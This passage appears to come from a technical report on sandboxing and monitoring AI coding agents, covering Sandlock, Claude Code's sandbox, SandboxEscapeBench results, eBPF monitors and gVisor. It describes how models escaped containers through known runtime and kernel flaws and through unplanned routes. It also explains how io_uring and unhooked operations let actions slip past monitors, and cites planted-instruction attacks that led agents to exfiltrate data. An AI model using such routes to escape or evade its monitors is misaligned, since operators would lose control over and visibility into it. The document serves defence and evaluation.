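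Sandlock creates the child process, applies the Landlock rules, installs the seccomp filter and makes the child wait until the supervisor is ready. When the command later tries to connect to a server, the supervisor duplicates the command's socket and copies the destination address. It checks the copy against an allowlist and makes the connection itself, as the safe pattern requires.

Starting a program is harder. A supervisor can't turn another process into a new program on its behalf, so the kernel has to continue the call and read the arguments a second time. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that could change the caller's memory, and refuses the call if it can't. The blanket warning in the Linux man-pages would rule this approach out. It appears sound if the supervisor finds every process that shares the memory, but it adds code to the trusted computing base. Sandlock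 has about 7,000 lines in all, which people can realistically review, though the kernel beneath it is far larger.

A developer can attach a function to Sandlock that receives these events and tightens the rules during a run, for example when curl, a common download tool, starts. Wang and Zheng warn that matching a command's name is a signal and not a boundary, because hostile code can rename the tool or contain its own version. A signal is still useful if it triggers a restriction that does not depend on names. For instance, when the function recognises the test runner, it can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. This implements a two-state rule, with "setting up" and "running untrusted code" as the states. If the function misses the change, the first state's permissions remain in force, so an operator should choose only permissions that would be tolerable for the whole run.

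Two other features, separately confined stages and reversible file changes, are aimed at harm that a single sandbox would permit.

Sandlock does best on start-up time. Wang and Zheng report about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 30 for bubblewrap and the similar tool firejail, 100 for Firecracker (a microVM system), 200 for gVisor (a kernel that runs as an ordinary program) and 300 for Docker. They measured only Sandlock and Docker, and give no method for the other three figures, so the order is more trustworthy than the ratios. Based on the median of 20 runs of a trivial command, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish.

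An agent that runs 30 commands a minute, each in a fresh sandbox, would spend about 9 seconds of every minute starting Docker containers, or about 0.2 seconds starting Sandlock. The difference is unimportant if the operator starts one container and runs every command in it. Sandlock's quick start matters most when each command needs different rules, or when leftovers from one command must not affect the next.

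Once running, the database Redis handled requests at the same rate under Sandlock as without it, within measurement noise, while under Docker it reached about 76% of that rate. Rules about particular servers add more delay because the supervisor handles every message. They raised the median time for a small message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the wait for a language model. Common tools such as Python, Node and the test runner pytest worked without changes once they had access to their temporary folders.

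There is less evidence that Sandlock confines programs. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders and creating too many processes, and all gave the intended result. The checks confirm that the rules work in ordinary cases, but the evaluation included no attempts to break out of Sandlock.

Sandlock's threat model also excludes flaws in the kernel, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing), attackers who already have administrator rights, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's shared resources. It assumes that the supervisor and the agent software that launches it are trustworthy. Sandlock limits memory by counting what a program requests through certain system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy programs but weaker than the kernel's own limits against hostile ones. They recommend a microVM for hostile code from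 many customers on one machine.

### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox uses two existing tools, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. By default, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer but can write only in the working folder and a temporary folder. A proxy outside the sandbox limits network access to approved domains.

Limits on files and on the network depend on each other. A command with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read. A command with unrestricted write access could get around the network limits by altering a program or settings file that a process outside the sandbox later uses.

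Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because Claude Code no longer has to ask before each command that stays within the sandbox's limits. This figure measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts may indirectly improve safety, because users pay less attention to each prompt as approvals accumulate.

The sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic says the agent's built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers and the user's own automation scripts run outside it. By October 2026 the sandbox was still off by default, and on Windows it worked only inside a Linux environment.

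In the exercise where Claude sent a colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, a sandboxed command could still have read the credentials file under the default settings. The command would then have needed approval to contact a new address, and the colleague might have given it. To block the read, the user has to add a rule. A rule in the sandbox's own settings restricts shell commands but not the built-in Read tool. A deny rule in Claude Code's permission settings restricts both, because Claude Code applies it to the tool and also copies the path into the sandbox.

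Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If one fails because of the restrictions, Claude may ask to retry it outside, and a person or a classifier decides, depending on the settings. The retry needs no new approval if the user has already created a rule approving that command. Users can also list commands that always run outside. Anthropic warns that if an entry covers a script in the working folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access. This list of names is part of the boundary, because a match removes the sandbox's limits. Sandlock's name matching, by contrast, only tightens its rules, so the kernel's limits still apply if a match is missed.

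If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. One setting makes it stop instead, and another prevents it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Organisations can impose both settings on their developers. Unless both are on, the sandbox does not meet Anderson's requirement that every access go through the monitor, although it may still prevent most accidents.

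### When the kernel or the container runtime has a flaw

Seccomp, Landlock and namespaces are all parts of the same kernel, which every process on the machine shares. A program that gains control of the kernel can bypass all of them. Using them together protects against a mistake in one set of rules, but it protects against a kernel flaw only if one of them keeps the program from reaching that flaw.

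Containers also depend on a runtime, the program that sets up the namespaces and starts the software inside. Docker and many other systems use one called runc. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, include two of its past flaws in a collection of documented container weaknesses:

- In 2019, researchers disclosed that a malicious container could overwrite the runc program on the host, in versions up to 1.0-rc6. The attacker's code would then run with full administrator rights the next time somebody started a container.
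- In 2024, researchers disclosed that runc left a handle to a host folder open where the container could use it. This is the same kind of mistake as a launcher that leaves a file open for the tests.

Installing a corrected version of runc fixes the problem in both cases. No container setting was wrong, and the operator's written rules would have been the same before and after the fix.

The kernel has had comparable flaws. One disclosed in 2016 was a race in its handling of shared memory, and one disclosed in 2022 involved its in-memory copies of files. Both let a process change files that it had permission only to read. Kernel updates fixed them, but a machine without those updates is still vulnerable, however strict its file rules are.

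### SandboxEscapeBench

These old flaws matter more if an agent can find and use them without help. Marchand and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure this. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent is placed in a container with a known weakness and succeeds if it reads a particular file on the host. Four of the weaknesses are in Kubernetes or related software for managing many containers, eight in the runtime or its settings, and six in the kernel.

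The agent gets a command line and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container. Its instructions state that it is in a container, should escape and has permission to try, but not which weakness is present. The results therefore measure how well an agent can escape when told to, not how often it would try to escape during ordinary work.

A security expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others independently gave similar ratings. The six tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take a specialist less than about half an hour. They mostly involve careless settings, such as a container with full privileges or one with write access to the host's settings folder. Each model tried each task five times, using up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt.

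Large models did well at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, which has seven tasks and includes both runc flaws, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. Neither succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Smaller models did much worse, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall success rate of 18%. Many attempts cost around a dollar, so someone who wants an agent to escape can afford to try repeatedly.

A model that has the skill to succeed can still score low if it stops early. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out, often after stating that the task was impossible or that it needed further authorisation. The Claude models from the same round nearly always continued until they had used all their tokens.

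Marchand and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 a hint that named the weakness. With small budgets, both models succeeded sooner. With larger budgets, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, while GPT-5 barely changed. For some models, finding the flaw is a large part of the difficulty, and a published advisory removes that part on any system that has not yet been updated.

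The overall result for Claude Opus 4.5 appears as 49% in one place and 56% in another, with no explanation. The lower figure fits the results by difficulty. The model succeeded in 40% of its 35 attempts at level 3, which is 14 successes. Even if it also succeeded in all 30 easier attempts, its total would be only 44 out of 90, or 49%. Thirteen of its attempts ended in errors, and excluding them would raise the success rate to 57%, so the higher figure may come from a different treatment of errors.

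Within two months of the first results, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5. It succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts, compared with 44 for Opus 4.5, but had 40 times as many tokens. This is a large advance, but comparing 100% with the earlier 49% or 56% exaggerates it, because the 100% is the share of tasks solved at least once and the earlier figures are shares of attempts.

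Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox in all 14 of its failed attempts, usually early on. Marchand and colleagues counted crashes as failures because a crash would attract attention in real use and end the agent's session. The score may therefore understate the model's skill, but a crash could still disrupt an operator's other work on the same machine.

During development, models also escaped by four routes the designers had not planned. Two used default login details on the virtual machine around the container, and two used kernel flaws other than the planted ones. The designers had meant each task to contain one weakness but had missed others, and an operator can easily miss weaknesses too.

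Every task in the benchmark contains a weakness that somebody has already documented, so the results do not show how likely an agent is to escape from an up-to-date and carefully configured container. The benchmark leaves out unknown flaws, side channels, escapes through a hypervisor and attempts to persuade a human operator. Nobody watches for suspicious activity during the tests, and the agent doesn't have to hide what it is doing, so a monitored system might stop some attempts that succeed here. But the agents had simple software around them and no web search, and a better-equipped agent might do more.

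Marchand and colleagues conclude that operators should treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises that kernel separation between containers is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the software doesn't need. The benchmark runs its containers inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes from its container is still inside the virtual machine.

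## eBPF as a monitor and as an enforcer

Seccomp and Landlock accept only rules of a fixed form. eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small checked programs into the kernel, lets an administrator write the rule as a program. Unlike a seccomp filter, the program can store information about earlier events, so it can check a rule such as "no network send after reading the secrets file". Where the program runs in the kernel determines whether it can enforce the rule or only report violations.

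### Loading a program into the kernel

Suppose an administrator wants a record of every file that an agent's test suite opens. They write a short program, usually in C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode for a simple virtual machine inside the kernel. A loader with administrator rights then passes the bytecode to the kernel in a system call.

Before accepting the program, the kernel analyses it with a component called the verifier. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and terminates on every input. The analysis is approximate, so it also rejects some safe programs. If the program passes, the kernel usually translates it into machine code. The loader then attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel where the program runs whenever execution reaches it.

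*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways the program exchanges data with ordinary processes. Maps are tables that keep their contents between the program's runs, such as a list of processes that have read the secrets file. A ring buffer is a queue of event records. An ordinary process reads them at its own pace, so the test suite doesn't have to wait for that process.

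The verifier protects the kernel from the program, but does not check that the program does what its author intended. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that pass the verifier. For example, a program may call a kernel function to copy data into a buffer, ignore the error returned when the copy fails, and use whatever the buffer already contained. A monitor with this bug could log the wrong file name.

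### Hooks that observe and hooks that refuse

| Hook | When the program runs | Can it refuse the operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | At an event that kernel developers have marked, such as the start of a system call | No |
| Kernel probe | At the start or end of almost any kernel function | Not normally |
| User-space probe | At a function in an ordinary program or library | No |
| Security-module hook | Just before the kernel grants an access | Yes |
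| Control-group network hook | When a chosen group of processes connects or sends data | Yes |

Linux access control systems such as SELinux and AppArmor make their decisions at security-module hooks. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* explains that privileged users can attach eBPF programs to these hooks too. Each program receives the kernel's description of the requested operation and returns zero to allow it or an error code to refuse it. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* warns that the meaning of the return value reverses when the program applies to a single control group, so that zero refuses the operation and one allows it.

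An eBPF program at an observing hook can still act by sending a signal that kills the offending process. In *ActPlane*, a policy engine for agents (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), "block" rules refuse an operation at a security-module hook before it happens, and "kill" rules terminate the process from a tracepoint afterwards.

The choice of hook also affects whether the monitor's information is correct. Suppose a test asks to open notes.txt. An eBPF program attached to the start of the system call receives the memory address of the file's name and, unlike a seccomp filter, can read the name at that address. The kernel then reads the name again, which allows a check-then-use race: if the name changes between the two reads, the log can show notes.txt although the kernel opened another file. The log can mislead even without a race, because notes.txt may be a link to the developer's password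 file, or the kernel may refuse to open it.

By the time a security-module hook for opening files runs, the kernel has copied the name, followed any links and found the file. The eBPF program receives the kernel's record of that file, which the test suite cannot alter, and the kernel opens the same file if the program allows it. To log only successful operations, a monitor can use hooks that run when an operation returns. Cui and colleagues' monitor, Agent-Warden, does this for reads and writes and checks that at least one byte moved.

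### Monitoring tools built for servers

Operators of server clusters already use several eBPF tools. Falco compares events with a set of rules and raises alerts. Tetragon can also kill processes or, on kernels built to allow it, make a system call return an error. KubeArmor translates an operator's policies into security-module rules, so it can block an access before it happens.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), King, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Falco's default rules can detect attacks on agents. They recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent in a container, some harmless and others with attacks such as tampered tools or planted instructions. They captured system calls with strace, an older tracing tool, and applied Falco's rules to the recordings. They measured the probability that a detector scores an attack higher than a harmless session,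 which is 0.5 for guessing. For Falco's default rules, it was about 0.57.

Those rules are meant for servers, where a new shell or an unexpected download is unusual, but agents routinely start shells and download packages. An operator could write better rules for agents, and the system call records contain useful evidence. A language model fine-tuned on them scored 0.922 on attack families absent from its training data.

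Some attacks are much easier to detect from kernel records, and others from the agent's conversation. When a tampered tool secretly copied credentials into a log, detectors scored an average of 0.976 with kernel records and 0.586 with the conversation and tool descriptions. When an instruction planted in a retrieved document changed only the agent's text, they averaged 0.703 with kernel records and 0.906 with the conversation. Detectors that used both kinds of evidence scored at least 0.83 on all twelve types of attack.

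However, these scores do not show how many false alarms an operator would get at a useful setting. Detectors can also learn incidental features of the software they are trained on. One detector scored only 0.662 on a different agent, largely because it relied on a count of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the other agent often did not.

### Linking the conversation to kernel events

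A kernel record might show that a process read the computer's list of user accounts and then contacted an unfamiliar server, but not whether anybody asked for this. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) is designed to supply this context by combining the agent's conversation with its system events.

AgentSight places user-space probes on the library functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic. It can therefore read the messages between the agent and the model without any change to the agent. Other eBPF programs record process starts, file opens and connections. An ordinary program then links the two streams using three clues:

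- The process descends from the agent.
- The event happens soon after a model response, within a window of 100–500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task. In one case study, an agent had to build a C project whose documentation led it to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent read the list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified an attack because the actions did not fit the task. A harmless program could have produced the same kernel events, but the conversation would differ, so the identical-events argument does not apply to a monitor that sees both.

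Two other case studies found an agent endlessly repeating a failed tool call and a team of six agents delaying one another with file locks. AgentSight slowed three development tasks, each run three times, by 0.4% to 4.9%. But three case studies do not give a detection rate, and there is no count of false alarms.

Which message led to which system call also has to be inferred, because the kernel doesn't record it. If two commands run at once, both fall within the same time window, so timing can't separate them. Matching arguments against the conversation fails when a script computes a file name that never appeared there. If a deceived agent schedules a job for an hour later, the system's scheduler starts it, outside both the time window and the agent's process tree.

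*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the delayed job. It labels each new prompt with a number and uses eBPF programs to pass the label to processes and files. A child process inherits its parent's label. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label with the file, and any process that later opens the file also gets the label.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, a scheduled job opened a network connection long after the agent had planted it. In the other, a malicious instruction was left during one session in a project's AGENTS.md file, which holds standing instructions for agents, and was followed in a later session. AgentLoupe traced each attack back to the conversation where it began. It slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine.

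Agent-Warden also carries labels through files, but it does not read the conversation. In its test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed this chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. It slowed a demanding workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. The labels last only while the kernel keeps its record of the file in memory, so a restart or a memory shortage can erase them.

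Labels show that a process opened a file written by a labelled process, so the connection doesn't have to be guessed from timing. They don't establish that the prompt caused the later action. *Tether* notes that system calls alone do not generally reveal exactly how data flows through a program. If a script reads a.txt and later writes b.txt, Tether assumes that data moved from the first to the second, even if the files are unrelated. This avoids missing a leak but creates some false links. AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels by starting a new one for every prompt, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how many of its links are wrong or missing.

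### From labels to refusals

ActPlane uses labels to enforce rules as well as to trace events. A process that reads the secrets file gets a label, which spreads to its children and to the files it writes. ActPlane blocks network connections from any process with the label, which extends the two-state rule to several programs. Another rule can stop an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since its last edit. Tetragon's rules, by contrast, mostly apply to one event at a time.

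Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects to find out how many an operating system could enforce. About 45% concern events that ActPlane can check, such as running a command or changing a file. Another 38% depend on what a file contains, and 17% concern only reasoning, communication or style.

A further test covered 38 of the enforceable policies in 190 simulated work sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. A language model had translated each policy into ActPlane's rule language. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three checks on the agent's prompts or tool calls detected 34–40%. These checks detected almost no violations when the forbidden action was inside a harmless-looking auxiliary file.

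A refusal did not always change the agent's behaviour. The agent went on to comply after 31% of detected violations when ActPlane returned a bare error, and after 98% when it explained the rule and how to satisfy it. But the version with explanations wrongly stopped 18 of the 76 sessions that had followed the rules, compared with 1 for the version without them. Nearly all of these errors came from rules that were too broad.

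In a separate safety benchmark of 361 workplace tasks, an agent without ActPlane acted unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, using rules that another model had written from the task descriptions. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside other services, where it had no suitable hook. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

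With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session and 6.5% to the compile time of the Linux kernel. The agent session spends much of its time waiting for a model, so slower system calls affect its total running time less. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%.

### Operations that miss the hook

A program in the kernel checks only the events that reach its hooks. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. A monitor in the kernel could in principle check 13 of them, more than a monitor anywhere else. (Of the other two, one stays entirely within the agent's memory, and one depends on which hooks are in use.)

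Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane with 15 actions and compared its log with that of a separate kernel sensor. ActPlane had checked seven actions and missed eight, which were seven tool calls and one network message sent by UDP. It lacked the hook needed to check UDP messages. The test measured coverage, not the quality of decisions, but it shows that an installed monitor can check far fewer actions than its position allows. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the kernel versions they tried, so an operator should check that a monitor is running and not just installed.

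A more widespread gap involves io_uring, a Linux feature for fast input and output. A program places requests in memory it shares with the kernel, which can carry out many of them without a separate system call for each. A monitor attached to the system calls for reading files or making connections therefore does not record these operations. In April 2025 the security company ARMO demonstrated a program that used io_uring to avoid detection by Falco and by Tetragon in its default configuration.

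Tetragon's developers responded that users could already attach Tetragon to functions deeper in the kernel. This is the general remedy, because the kernel runs its security-module hooks for io_uring requests as well as for ordinary system calls. Another remedy is to block io_uring altogether, as Docker's default seccomp filter does. The problem persists in newer tools, as Cui and colleagues list io_uring among the operations that Agent-Warden cannot observe.

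They also list memory-mapped files. Once a program has mapped a file into its memory, it can change the contents through ordinary memory writes, without further system calls. A security-module hook can block the mapping, but it does not run for each write.

### Lost events and late alerts

The ring buffer has a fixed size, so if a test suite starts hundreds of processes at once and the monitoring process falls behind, the buffer fills up and new records are lost. AgentSight reduces this risk by using in-kernel filters to discard events from unrelated processes. AgentLoupe keeps at most about 128 KiB of each captured message and marks the record as incomplete if it cuts anything. A rule that refuses operations inside the kernel still takes effect when the buffer is full, although the operator may lose the report of the refusal.

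Alerts also take time. A process may have already sent the file by the time a tracepoint program kills it. A second language model takes even longer to assess the record, so AgentSight is more useful for investigating an attack than for stopping a quick one.

Tether avoids the delay by holding back the effects. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the files, stops outgoing requests at a proxy, and releases the results only if its policy allows them. In two coding-agent benchmarks it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes harm that breaks no rule about data or privileges, and interactions with services it cannot trace.

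### Flaws in the verifier and the kernel

eBPF adds code to the trusted computing base. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, studied flaws recorded between 2016 and 2025 and examined the causes of 642 in detail. The largest share was in the runtime, the kernel code that accepted programs use while they run, and fewer were in the verifier. A program can therefore pass a correct check and still trigger a flaw later.

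Adding another check can introduce new bugs. Researchers have built a proof checker inside the kernel to let the verifier accept more safe programs, and *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the checker. Some could have led the kernel to accept an unsafe program.

A verifier flaw is usually hard for an agent without administrator rights to exploit, because the kernel does not let the agent load security-module programs. An agent with those rights on the host might not need a flaw, since it could detach the monitor. This is a good reason to run the agent under a separate, unprivileged user ID.

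No eBPF monitor can protect itself from a compromised kernel, because the attacker then controls the code that runs the hooks and delivers the records. Cui and colleagues and ActPlane both explicitly assume that the kernel is not compromised. The monitor may record the first steps of an attack on the kernel, but operators can trust those records later only if they promptly send them to another machine.

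### What isolation hides from the host

A container shares the host's kernel, so an eBPF program on the host can record every process, file open and connection inside it. When a program inside a virtual machine opens a file, the guest kernel handles the call, so the host's file-open hooks do not run. The host records mainly the activity of the hypervisor process, such as reads from a virtual disk.

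gVisor has a similar effect, since it answers an application's system calls itself. The host's hooks run for the calls that gVisor makes, which need not match those of the application. gVisor can send a monitor its own record of the application's calls, but the monitor then depends on gVisor for that information.

Companies encountered this problem with Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine appeared to their endpoint security software as one opaque process. Anthropic responded with event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but acknowledges that they are not live monitoring. The logs can help a security team reconstruct a theft of files, but they can't stop one in progress.

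An operator can instead run an eBPF monitor inside the virtual machine, where it has access to the guest's processes and files. But the monitor then depends on the guest kernel, and an agent that gains administrator rights in the guest may be able to switch it off or falsify its records. The host can still observe changes to shared folders and network traffic that leaves the virtual machine. The agent can't tamper with those observations from inside the guest, but they contain much less detail about what it was doing.

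## gVisor: a second kernel in user space

Under seccomp, Landlock and ordinary containers, an agent's code makes its system calls to the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program that handles the agent's system calls and makes calls to the host only when necessary. Anthropic uses gVisor to isolate the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, the company's chat service.

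### One file read, step by step

Suppose the agent's test suite runs in a gVisor sandbox and reads notes.txt from the project folder. It first makes a system call to open the file, as it would on any Linux machine. gVisor intercepts the call before the host kernel carries it out and passes it to the Sentry, the program that acts as the sandbox's kernel. Each sandbox has its own Sentry.

The Sentry keeps its own tables of processes, users and mounted folders, and uses them to check whether the test process may open notes.txt. It normally can't open the file itself because it has no access to the host's file system, so it sends a request to the Gofer, a separate process that handles the container's files and has no access to the network. The Gofer opens notes.txt and can pass the Sentry an open file descriptor. According to gVisor's *Resource Model*, this is normally the only way for the Sentry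 to get one.

When the test suite then tries to read the file, the Sentry calls read on that descriptor, copies the contents into the test suite's memory and lets it continue. The host kernel has carried out the Gofer's open and the Sentry's read, but no system call from the test suite.

Many calls involve the host even less. If a process asks for its own ID number, the Sentry looks the number up in its table and makes no host call, according to gVisor's introduction for security researchers. If one sandboxed process waits for data from another, the Sentry may make a host call, but only to put a thread to sleep until the data arrives.

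The Sentry runs under a strict seccomp filter. In 2019, according to gVisor's account of the design, the Sentry implemented 237 system calls for the programs inside but needed only 53 host calls, or 68 with networking. The number of permitted host calls has since grown. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five sandbox products, found 84 in May 2026. In the default configuration, the filter stops the Sentry from starting programs or opening connections on the host. Programs inside the sandbox can still do both there, because the Sentry implements these operations itself. If the Sentry attempts a forbidden call, the host kernel kills the sandbox.

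Seccomp works better on gVisor than on the agent's code. A filter on a test suite has to allow every system call that some test might need, which varies by project. gVisor's filter only has to allow the calls gVisor itself makes, so the same short list works for every project.

### Why one flaw is usually not enough

The Sentry makes its own system calls to the host, with arguments it has built, and never forwards a program's call, even after approving it. Forwarding the call would let the program reach the host's code with arguments it chose, and exploit a check-then-use race. Sandlock's supervisor also makes its own calls for network connections, but gVisor does this for everything.

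A sandboxed program therefore can't reach a flaw in Linux's code for a particular call unless the Sentry itself uses that code. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) describes a flaw in Linux's handling of raw network packets that Docker containers could reach under their default settings. gVisor does not implement the feature that contained the flaw, so the attack didn't work there. By default, gVisor also does not implement io_uring, whose operations some eBPF monitors miss.

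The Sentry has flaws, but an attacker who exploits one gains control of a process that can't open files or start programs on the host. To go further, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the part of Linux behind the permitted calls. The two kernels share no code. Linux is written mostly in C, where programming mistakes often corrupt memory, while the Sentry is written in Go, which prevents most such mistakes. The Sentry's developers keep code that bypasses Go's protections in specially named files so that reviewers can find it.

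gVisor's kernel was written separately from Linux, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both. This separation gives less assurance against an attacker who deliberately looks for one flaw in each, and agents can now search for flaws with little effort. The kernels are also not wholly independent, because gVisor is designed to match Linux's behaviour, including its bugs. If the design of a Linux interface is flawed, and not just the code behind it, gVisor could reproduce the flaw.

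### Settings that weaken the boundary

The Sentry normally uses its own network stack, the code that builds and interprets network messages. An operator can switch to the host's stack for speed, but the Sentry can then create sockets on the host, and the sandboxed program can reach flaws in Linux's network code. Another setting, directfs, lets the Sentry open files itself, which removes part of the separation between the Sentry and the Gofer. gVisor's *Security Model* lists both settings as exceptions to the limits on host calls, so anyone relying on those limits needs to know whether either is enabled.

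Operators can also choose how gVisor intercepts system calls. The default method, Systrap, uses seccomp to stop each call and works on machines without virtualization support. The alternative, KVM, uses the processor's virtualization features. The two methods depend on different parts of Linux, so a flaw in one part may affect only one method.

When a sandbox uses a graphics processor, gVisor still protects against Linux kernel flaws but not against every flaw in NVIDIA's driver, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the guide to sandboxes in Google's managed container service. The guide also warns that storage drivers run outside the sandbox, sometimes with high privileges, and need their own protection.

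gVisor's command for quick tests lets the sandbox read the host's entire file system by default, so an operator who tries out an agent this way exposes every password file on the machine to it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also found that gVisor discards any AppArmor profile in a container's settings without warning, so adding one provides no extra protection. If a flaw or mistake in the container software starts the container without gVisor, the Sentry never runs.

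### What gVisor counts as a failure

gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* sorts security problems by their effect and by the access an attacker starts with. It lists six events that cross the sandbox boundary:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| Escape | Code from the sandbox runs on the host |
| Host data access | The sandbox reads host files, or details about them, that it was not meant to see |
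| Exfiltration | The sandbox sends data out in a way that its configuration was meant to prevent |
| Movement between sandboxes | The attacker runs code in another sandbox on the same host |
| Denial of service to the host | The sandbox crashes or disables the host kernel |
| Denial of service to a neighbour | The sandbox disrupts another sandbox on the same host |

The policy decides which reports get a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. It is not a warranty, but it allows a precise statement of what gVisor is meant to guarantee. With T for the trusted computing base:

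*For every program p that runs inside: if T is correct and the configuration does not itself allow the event, none of the six events occurs.*

The program may have administrator rights inside the sandbox, and for most of the events the attacker may also have supplied the container's file system. The attacker is assumed not to control the rest of the configuration. T includes the Sentry, the Gofer, the host kernel, the hardware and the software that starts the sandbox. The design should prevent an escape even if the Sentry alone has a flaw, so the policy requires a reported escape to affect the host beyond both of gVisor's layers.

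Damage inside one sandbox is not a boundary failure. gVisor's security policy does not treat it as critical, even if a program gains administrator rights there, reads another user's files there, corrupts data or crashes the whole sandbox. If an agent deletes everything in a project folder that the operator has made writable, gVisor has worked as designed.

Two of the policy's examples involve the same act, reading a host file, but lead to opposite verdicts:

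- An attacker with administrator rights in the sandbox reads an arbitrary file on the host. This qualifies for a CVE.
- An attacker who can configure the sandbox mounts a host directory in it and then reads the files there. This does not qualify, because giving a sandbox access to mounted files is what the setting is for.

To count as a gVisor vulnerability under the policy, a flaw must also be specific to gVisor. If an operator turns on host networking and an attacker takes over the host through a flaw in Linux's network code, the failure counts as Linux's, but the operator has still lost control of the machine. A company that runs gVisor as a service may promise more than the project does, for example by refusing configurations that mount sensitive directories. If it fails to keep that promise, the vulnerability would be the company's.

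gVisor's policy covers disruption through specific flaws, but not ordinary overuse of the processor when the operator has set no resource limits. gVisor also leaves defence against hardware side channels to the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that timing could reveal whether another gVisor sandbox had recently read a file, if both sandboxes used files from the same cached image.

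### The public record

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found seven CVEs in gVisor's whole history. The table lists six of them. It also draws on the tracking site releasealert.dev and on two entries, *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) and *CVE-2023-7258* (2024), in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

| Flaw | Effect | Class | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the Sentry's host-call filter (CVE-2018-16359) | Renaming files on the host | Escape | 2018 |
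| Memory error in the Sentry's shared-memory code | Overwriting the memory of administrator processes in the sandbox | Inside one sandbox | November 2018 |
| Weak random numbers in the network stack (CVE-2024-10026) | Revealing a local network address and an identifier that lasts until restart | Host data access | October 2023 |
| Predictable network port numbers (CVE-2024-10603) | Revealing information about the host | Host data access | November 2023 |
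| Error in tracking mounted folders (CVE-2023-7258) | Crashing the attacker's own sandbox | Inside one sandbox | December 2023 |
| Wrong handling of file permissions (CVE-2025-2713) | Reading restricted files in the sandbox | Inside one sandbox | March 2024 |

The seventh flaw also dates from 2018 and was not an escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class the filter gap as gVisor's only escape, but its published effect was renaming host files. Under the project's current policy, an escape means running code on the host, and no published flaw is known to have allowed that. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted three gVisor CVEs in the 24 months to 20 May 2026, none of them an escape, while the container runtime runc had four, all escapes.

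The flaws in random numbers and port numbers limit the argument about two kernels. A mistake in the Sentry's network stack was enough to let an attacker learn something about the host, without a second flaw in Linux. A second layer helps against an attacker who tries to run code on the host, but it can't undo a leak from the Sentry. Developers were still fixing related uses of weak random numbers in April 2026.

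A short list of CVEs is reassuring only about flaws that people have found, reported and numbered. gVisor's developers usually release a fix before they announce the CVE, and for the four most recent flaws the gap was between 165 and 458 days. Operators who waited for a CVE before updating ran vulnerable versions for months without knowing it, while those who installed every release already had the fixes. Some fixed flaws never receive a CVE number, particularly those that stay inside one sandbox, although three such flaws in the table did.

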